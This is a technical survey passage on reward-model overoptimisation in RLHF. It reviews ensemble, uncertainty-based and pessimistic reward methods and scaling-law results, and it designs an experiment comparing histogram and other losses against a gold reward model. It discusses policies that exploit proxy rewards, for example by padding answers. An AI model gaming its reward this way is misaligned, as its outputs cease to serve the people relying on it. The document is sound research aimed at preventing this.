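Reward models that give similar scores on their training data can still give different scores to an unfamiliar response. Coste and colleagues used this difference to estimate how uncertain the predicted reward is. They trained ensembles of five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and tried three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance.

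Hahami and colleagues show that all three ways of combining the scores follow from the pessimistic reward if each model's score is treated as an equally likely outcome. The mean and the lowest score are its two limits, and the variance penalty is the Gaussian formula with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

To see how the rules differ, suppose a policy can write a good answer that all five models score at 3.5, or a padded one that some or all of them overrate:

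| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Padded, four models wrong | 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 | 4.20 | 1.00 | 2.92 |
| Padded, all models wrong | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

If one of the five models gives the padded answer a low score, both pessimistic rules rank the good answer above it, but the mean doesn't. If all five overrate the padded answer in the same way, none of the rules corrects the error.

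Coste and colleagues measured the results with a separate gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. Under best-of-n, neither pessimistic rule led to overoptimisation, even with 12,500 samples, but taking the mean of the models' rewards did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Under PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger. These results are direct evidence that penalising disagreement between models can reduce overoptimisation, though none of the models used a histogram loss.

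The variance penalty also kept the policy closer to responses on which the models agreed. With noisy labels, the variance between models rose about 2.5-fold during PPO when the policy was rewarded with the mean, but by about 20% with a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$. Tying $\lambda$ to the KL penalty of 0.01 would give $\lambda = 50$, 500 times as strong as the penalty used. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen $\lambda$ may compensate for poorly calibrated variances, so developers should probably tune it.

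All five models started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same labels, so they could easily share a preference for, say, long answers. Eisenstein and colleagues, who also tested ensembles in a 2023 paper, found that members can share failure modes, according to Hahami and colleagues. They also found that taking the lowest score can work worse than taking the mean if the ensemble is too small or its members are too similar.

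An ensemble of histogram-trained models could separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If model $j$ of $K$ predicts a distribution with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, the total variance is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_j^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(\mu_j-\bar\mu)^2$$

The first term includes label disagreement and the chosen smoothing width, and the second estimates uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Developers worried about overoptimisation could penalise only the second term.

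Training on ratings would also avoid a problem that *RewardUQ* identifies in Bradley–Terry ensembles. Two models can agree on every comparison while their scores differ by a constant, which inflates the ensemble's variance. *RewardUQ* adds a loss term that centres each model's scores on zero. Models trained on the same rating scale already share a zero point. But none of these studies tested a histogram ensemble, and its members could still share errors.

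### Distance from the training data

A cheaper way to estimate ignorance is to measure how far a response lies from the training data. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, do this with a single reward model. Let $u$ be the model's representation of a response just before the output layer, and let $u_i$ be the representations of the training responses. Their estimate is

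$$U = b\sqrt{u^\top M^{-1} u}, \qquad M = aI + \sum_i u_i u_i^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. For example, suppose 10,000 training representations have length 1 and all point in the same direction. With $a = 1$, a new response of the same length that points in that direction gets an uncertainty of $0.01b$. One that points in a perpendicular direction gets $b$, a hundred times as much.

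Zhang and colleagues trained policies against 7-billion-parameter reward models and compared the proxy rewards with those of a 13-billion-parameter gold model. On both their dialogue and summary data sets, $U$ rose as the gap between proxy and gold rewards widened. The variance of an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, especially for summaries.

In a separate experiment, they trained reward models on human preferences, and GPT-4 and human annotators judged the policies' answers. On summaries, penalising each response by its own $U$ won 50% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 30%. Their full method, AdvPO, won 75% and lost 18%. AdvPO looks for the output weights least favourable to the policy as a whole and measures the policy against reference answers. The reference answers account for much of the gain, because AdvPO beat a version without them by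 74% to 17%.

The uncertainty estimate depends on the model's representations, not its output layer, so developers could try adding it to a histogram-trained reward model. But it detects only unfamiliar responses, so it could miss a bias that many training labels share.

*RewardUQ* finds no clear winner among methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty. It compares ensembles of output heads, ensembles of lightweight adapters, a Bayesian output layer, and dropout, which Viswanathan and colleagues used to group responses with similar scores. The base model's size and earlier training affected the results most. Methods that kept the base model frozen did much better when it was already a reward model. All the tests used fixed sets of preference comparisons, so they don't show which method best protects a policy from overoptimisation during training.

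### Learning the width from comparisons

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, proposed a model, PURM, that they say captures both kinds of uncertainty. It predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response. The chance that the chosen response wins is the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over the possible score gaps $z$:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}\right], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_c-\mu_r,\; s_c^2+s_r^2\big)$$

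If the chosen response's mean reward is 2 points higher than the rejected response's, raising the standard deviation of the gap from 0 to 2 lowers the predicted chance that the chosen response is preferred from 88% to 77%. If its mean is 2 points lower, the same change raises that chance from 12% to 23%. Training therefore narrows the distributions when the model ranks a pair correctly and widens them when it ranks a pair wrongly. As with HL-Gauss, this happens only on training data.

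PURM doesn't penalise the standard deviation directly. Its penalty is 10 times the average overlap between a response's distribution and those of earlier responses. For two distributions the overlap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 s_1 s_2}{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(s_1^2+s_2^2)}\right)$$

The overlap depends on the mean as well as the width. Suppose all earlier responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new response with the same distribution incurs the full penalty of 10. One with a mean of 4 incurs a penalty of 5.2 if its standard deviation is 3, but only 1.4 if its standard deviation is 1. Among high-scoring responses, the penalty rises with the width, as intended. But a response that the model confidently overrates gets a high score and a low penalty.

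Sun and colleagues used PPO to train a 3-billion-parameter policy against several reward models. As an independent measure, GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's:

| Reward | Training step of peak | Peak win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 896 | 50.3% |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 896 | 47.8% |
| PURM with overlap penalty | 960 | 54.7% |

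PURM reached the highest win rate and peaked latest, so it delayed overoptimisation. Without the penalty, its results were close to those of the Bradley–Terry model, although it scored slightly higher on RewardBench (84.2% against 82.9%). Learning a distribution but using only its mean was therefore not enough to reduce overoptimisation here. Penalising the standard deviation worked less well than penalising the overlap, so a penalty based on a histogram's width looks less promising.

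The evidence that PURM detects ignorance is weaker. Its uncertainty was higher on mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat, while the ensemble's uncertainty hardly changed. But Sun and colleagues measured PURM's uncertainty as the average overlap between the reward distributions it predicted for the responses in each data set. That average is also high when the model gives the responses similar scores, even if each distribution is narrow.

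### Lowering the scores of likely exploits

Developers can also make a reward model pessimistic without estimating uncertainty. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it against its own favourites. At each step, they sample 64 responses per prompt from the starting policy and take the one with the highest score, $y_{\text{best}}$. With $y_{\text{ref}}$ for a response from a reference policy, the loss is

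$$L = \big[r_\theta(x,y_{\text{best}}) - r_\theta(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big] + 10\,L_{\text{BT}}$$

The first term lowers the score of the selected response relative to the reference, and the second keeps the model consistent with the annotators' choices. If the selected response resembles ones that annotators preferred, lowering its score makes the second term larger. If it is an exploit unlike anything in the data, its score can fall with little effect on the second term.

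They tested the method with PPO on a summarisation task. The win rates come from an independent judge, Qwen-2.5-32B, which compared the policy's summaries with human ones:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | Final KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |

Without a KL penalty, pessimistic fine-tuning prevented a collapse in quality, but its best win rate was only 0.6 points above that of an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. The method did better on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the classifier that had labelled the training data also supplied the true reward. It scored 98.3 there, against 91.8 for ordinary PPO with a KL penalty.

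Under best-of-n on the first task, the advantage over the ordinary reward model was 9.8 points with 16 samples, 4.6 with 32, 7.2 with 64 and 2.6 with 128, so it shrank overall but not steadily.

Developers could fine-tune a histogram-trained model in the same way by applying the first term to its mean and replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with the histogram loss on ratings. Unlike a penalty on the histogram's width, this could correct the model when it overrates a response with a narrow prediction. It would still miss exploits too rare to appear among the 64 samples and exploits that receive high ratings.

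## How to test whether the loss reduces overoptimisation

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a reward model with HL-Gauss, or any other histogram loss, and plotted gold reward against KL divergence. Researchers could run this test with existing methods.

### The closest experiments so far

*MOSLIM* (2025) uses the most similar loss. Its reward model has a separate output head for each preference objective, and each head learns to sort responses into levels of intensity using the one-bin loss. Dorka trained policies against a distributional reward model but had no independent measure of the policies' quality.

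The nearest evidence on squared error comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. They trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model with two output heads on a shared network. One head learned from comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the other used squared error to predict ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. They then optimised against the model with PPO and with best-of-n of up to 405 samples (5 nats).

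Gold reward was clearly higher with the joint model than with a model trained only on comparisons, even when the reward came from the joint model's Bradley–Terry head alone. But the joint model was also trained on attribute ratings, which the other model never received, so the gain may come more from the extra labels than from the loss. The gold model also did not label the training data, so part of the gap between proxy and gold reward may reflect a difference between its preferences and those in the data.

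### The gold-reward design and its curves

In the design that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022, a large gold reward model stands in for human annotators. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold reward followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

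The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a gold reward of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, where the gold reward is 1. This is 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.2 moves the peak to 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, and raises the gold reward there to 1.25.

The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so its peak is more sensitive to $\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79.

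Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different kinds of error. Random errors in the proxy lower $\alpha$, because some of the optimisation selects for noise. They attribute most of $\beta$ to failures on responses unlike the training data. A histogram loss that only reduced random error should therefore raise $\alpha$, while one that made the reward model more robust should lower $\beta$. The table compares two changes that produce the same peak of 1.25:

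| KL divergence (nats) | Samples | Original curve | $\beta$ lowered to 0.2 | $\alpha$ raised to 1.118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.24 |
| 6.25 | 1,407 | 0.94 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 9 | 22,025 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.10 |

The two changes are hard to tell apart near the peak, so an experiment has to continue well past it.

When Gao and colleagues increased the proxy's size, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both changed smoothly for best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, they could keep $\alpha$ the same for every size and explain the improvement by changing only $\beta$. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the KL divergence at the peak, so a test of the loss can probably use a small policy.

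More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. To test whether these proxies just needed more training steps, the researchers ran four passes through the data instead of one. The gold reward did not change, whereas one pass through four times as much data raised it substantially. This suggests that a histogram loss won't help much if it mainly lets a reward model reach the same fit in fewer steps. It could still help if it leads to a better fit than extra steps would.

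### What later studies changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 judging quality, the formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, the form used for best-of-n, did about as well. Researchers comparing losses should therefore report the measured gold rewards as well as the fitted constants.

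Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested how the amount of data affects the highest gold reward reached under best-of-n. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that reward and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to tell apart. $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse, explaining 80.3%.

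They also prove a limit for a simplified case in which the gold rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, a policy with KL divergence $K$ can gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

With 100,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, optimisation beyond 7.6 nats can't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons would extend the useful range by only 2.3 nats. The limit holds however developers use the comparisons, so in this model a better loss can help them approach the limit but not exceed it. Real reward models can exceed the limit because they generalise from one response to another.

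These results indicate how large an effect to expect. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 11%. A change of loss that raised the peak gold reward by 10% could therefore help about as much as ten times the data, but an improvement of that size would be hard to detect in a small experiment.

A test at only one strong KL penalty could miss a difference between losses that appears at a weaker one. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), the effect of a proxy's errors grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

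### Repeated rounds of labelling

Developers often collect new preferences on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues predicted the effect of dividing the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and the distances add up, the gold reward is $\beta d \log k$ higher than with one round. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $d = 3$, a second round adds 1.04, a third 0.61 and a fourth 0.43.

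*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive at high KL divergences for every method of combining the data.

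Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best, but this also gave it more data. The improvements were still large when the amount of data was held constant, so labelling newer responses helped, in addition to having more labels. Averaging old and new reward models gave no clear advantage over using the latest one.

Restarting the policy from its original parameters in every round was the most reliable method. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they were overoptimised. This casts doubt on Gao and colleagues' assumption that progress adds up across rounds.

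Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold rewards, because an average can hide errors among the highest scores. The mismatch grew again at high KL divergences in every round. This measure would suit a test of HL-Gauss because, in regression, HL-Gauss reduced typical errors more than large ones.

The first round gives the cleanest test of the loss, because every reward model can train on the same responses. From the second round on, each policy produces its own training data. A second round would still be worth running, because fresh labels might remove any advantage the histogram loss had.

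### Labels that suit every loss

A gold model can supply ratings for HL-Gauss and comparisons for Bradley–Terry from the same pairs of responses. Researchers can map its scores onto a fixed scale, such as 0 to 4, and add noise to imitate annotators. They can use the noisy ratings directly for the regression losses and, for Bradley–Terry, label the response with the higher noisy rating as the winner.

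Coste and colleagues imitated disagreement between annotators by flipping 25% of comparisons. If the gold scores of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and each rating adds independent normal noise with standard deviation $s$, the ratings put a share $\arctan(s)/\pi$ of pairs in the wrong order. Setting $s = 1$ also gives 25%, but most of the errors fall on pairs with similar gold scores, as they probably would with human annotators.

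Two ratings contain more information than one comparison because they also show how large the difference is. If HL-Gauss beats Bradley–Terry, the reason could therefore be the labels rather than the loss. Training an extra Bradley–Terry model on soft labels calculated from the gap between the two ratings would help to check this.

### The reward models to compare

The experiment needs eight main versions, or arms. Those trained on ratings copy the controls that Imani and colleagues used in ordinary regression:

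| Arm | Output | Training loss | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | One unbounded score | Squared error | Baseline for ratings |
| Squared error with clipping | One unbounded score | Squared error, long gradients shortened | Occasional long gradients |
| Bounded scalar | One score limited by a sigmoid | Squared error | Limited range |
| Softmax with squared error | Mean of the bins | Squared error on the mean | The histogram's output layer |
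| One-bin | Mean of the bins | Cross-entropy, hard target | Cross-entropy without smoothing |
| HL-Gauss | Mean of the bins | Cross-entropy, Gaussian target | The full method |
| Bradley–Terry | One unbounded score | Logistic loss on pairs | Standard practice |
| Bradley–Terry with label smoothing | One unbounded score | Logistic loss, soft labels | Soft targets without a histogram |

The bounded scalar should have the same limits as the histogram's reward, from the first bin centre to the last. The one-bin arm needs narrow bins, or rounding will put it at a disadvantage. With 100 bins on a 0–4 scale, rounding changes a label by at most about 0.02 points, far less than the simulated noise.

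Many training libraries clip gradients by default, so researchers should switch clipping off in every arm except the one that tests it. If an arm can't train without clipping, that result is worth reporting.

All the arms should start from the same pretrained network and train on the same responses in the same order. They should also get equal tuning effort, so if the researchers try 20 combinations of learning rate, smoothing width and number of bins for HL-Gauss, they should try 20 settings for squared error too. Cross-entropy and squared error have different units, so the researchers should choose each arm's settings using a measure that applies to every arm, such as accuracy at ranking held-out pairs.

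Experimenters should also record how much the gradient norm varies during training in each arm. Without this measurement, the experiment could show that HL-Gauss reduces overoptimisation, but not whether steadier gradients contributed to the reduction.

Another arm would separate the effect of a better fit from the loss's other properties. Suppose HL-Gauss ranks 74% of held-out pairs correctly and squared error ranks 71%. The researchers can save copies of the HL-Gauss model during training and optimise a policy against the copy that reached 71%. That copy has also had less training, so they should repeat the comparison with an HL-Gauss model trained fully on less data. If models with equal held-out loss are equally robust, as Gao and colleagues' results weakly suggest, HL-Gauss would have no advantage in these comparisons.

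### Optimising against each reward model

Best-of-n is the better place to begin because it takes less compute, as every arm can share one pool of responses. Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. Coste and colleagues used 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and generating and scoring them took about 700 hours on A100 processors. The gold model needs to score the pool only once, and each new reward model then scores the same responses.

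Researchers can calculate the result for every $n$ from the same pool. If they sort the $N$ responses to a prompt from the lowest proxy score to the highest, and $g_i$ is the gold reward of the response in position $i$, the expected gold reward of best-of-n is

$$\hat R_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, g_i$$

The fraction is the chance that response $i$ has the highest proxy score in a random set of $n$. When $n$ is close to $N$, the estimate depends on only a few responses per prompt, so the pool should be several times larger than the largest $n$ of interest.

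The same pool can also be used to simulate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Aouad and colleagues did this by weighting each response by an exponential function of its proxy score, which approximates the best policy under a given penalty without training one. But a pool of 8,192 responses can't represent a KL divergence above 9 nats, and PPO often reaches much higher values, so the experiment also needs to train actual policies with two or more KL penalty strengths.

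Before that training, the researchers have to put the rewards on a common scale. Suppose the scores for one prompt typically have a standard deviation of 0.5 under HL-Gauss and 3 under Bradley–Terry. With the same KL coefficient, the penalty would be six times as strong relative to the HL-Gauss rewards as it is relative to the Bradley–Terry rewards. The researchers can remove this difference by dividing each model's scores by their average standard deviation within a prompt, measured on the starting policy's responses. Gao and colleagues rescaled their scores only after the experiments, which was reasonable because most of their runs had no KL penalty.

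A bounded reward stays bounded after this rescaling. But rescaling may hide a practical difference, because policies learn slowly from rewards that vary little, so the researchers should also report the original standard deviations.

Some of the test prompts should come from a different source than the training data. GRM resisted overoptimisation in Yang and colleagues' experiments, but when Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested it on prompts from a different data set, its gold reward fell as n increased in best-of-n sampling.

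### What each result would show

The most important comparison is between HL-Gauss and squared error at equal KL divergence. The other arms help explain any difference. In the table, "does as well" means reaching a similar gold reward at the same KL divergence.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| HL-Gauss predicts held-out ratings better than squared error, but the gold rewards are the same | The better fit didn't remove the errors that policies exploit |
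| HL-Gauss gives higher gold rewards, but not at matched accuracy | The better fit reduces overoptimisation |
| HL-Gauss gives higher gold rewards even at matched accuracy | Another property of the loss helps |
| Squared error with clipping does as well as HL-Gauss | Shortening occasional long gradients is enough |
| The bounded scalar does as well as HL-Gauss | The limited range explains the gain |
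| Softmax with squared error does as well, but the bounded scalar doesn't | The gain comes from the output layer, beyond its limited range |
| HL-Gauss beats one-bin, and label smoothing improves Bradley–Terry | Soft targets help |
| The bounded arms do better under PPO but not under best-of-n | Bounded rewards may help by steadying PPO's critic, as Fu and colleagues found |
| HL-Gauss declines less after its peak, but the peak is lower | The loss protects the policy at some cost in quality |

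The one-bin arm also tests whether steadier gradients explain any reduction in overoptimisation. In regression, one-bin trained about as smoothly as HL-Gauss. If the recorded gradients are again similar and steadier gradients are the cause, one-bin should reduce overoptimisation nearly as much as HL-Gauss. If only HL-Gauss reduces it, its soft targets are the more likely cause.

Several explanations could also be true at once. For example, the bounded scalar might account for half of the gain and a better fit for the rest. The researchers should therefore report the size of each difference instead of choosing one explanation.

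### Mistakes that would mislead

The proxy reward and held-out accuracy cannot replace the gold reward. Yang and colleagues tested a version of Bradley–Terry that requires a minimum gap between the two scores. With Mistral and 40,000 training pairs, it lowered the average RewardBench score from 68.2 to 62.8. Yet when they trained reward models with the same kind of loss on a different set of pairs and optimised against those models, they found them more robust.

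Comparing policies after the same number of training steps can make two arms look different even when they lie on the same curve. Suppose both arms have $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, but one policy moves half as far per step. When the faster policy has reached 36 nats, the slower one has reached 9. Their gold rewards are 0.62 and 1.35 respectively, so the slower arm looks more than twice as good. Yang and colleagues plotted their PPO results against training samples, which doesn't rule out this problem. Wolf and colleagues avoided it by grouping results from all their runs by KL divergence.

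KL divergence is an imperfect measure of optimisation too. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that increase the divergence without affecting either reward. Plotting the gold reward against the rescaled proxy reward provides a second check. If HL-Gauss looks better on only one of the two plots, the evidence that it reduces overoptimisation is weak.

The peak gold reward is useful for comparing methods. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) reports peaks of 1.43 for its proposed method, 1.27 for GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for a standard robust method. The last figure shows that protection against reward errors can lose more quality than it saves. But developers without a gold model don't know when the gold reward has peaked, so they also need to know how far it falls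 afterwards.

With too few random seeds, a chance difference can look like an effect. Repeating PPO against one reward model doesn't capture the differences between reward-model seeds that Coste and colleagues found, so each arm needs several separately trained reward models. If peak gold reward has a standard deviation of 0.2 between seeds, the difference between two arms has a standard error of 0.16 with three models per arm. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.25 would require about ten models per arm. Wolf and colleagues used eight seeds for most of their settings.

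The gold model may also share the proxy's flaws. If both give higher rewards to long answers, a policy that pads its responses will raise both rewards, and the padding will look like an improvement. This is most likely when the two models come from the same family or were trained on similar data. A second gold model from a different family, trained on different data, would reveal some of these cases. Researchers could also plant a known flaw by raising the ratings of hedged answers in part of the training data, then count how often each policy hedges. To find flaws that the gold models miss, people could compare answers from the HL-Gauss and squared-error policies at the same KL divergence, without knowing which policy produced each answer.
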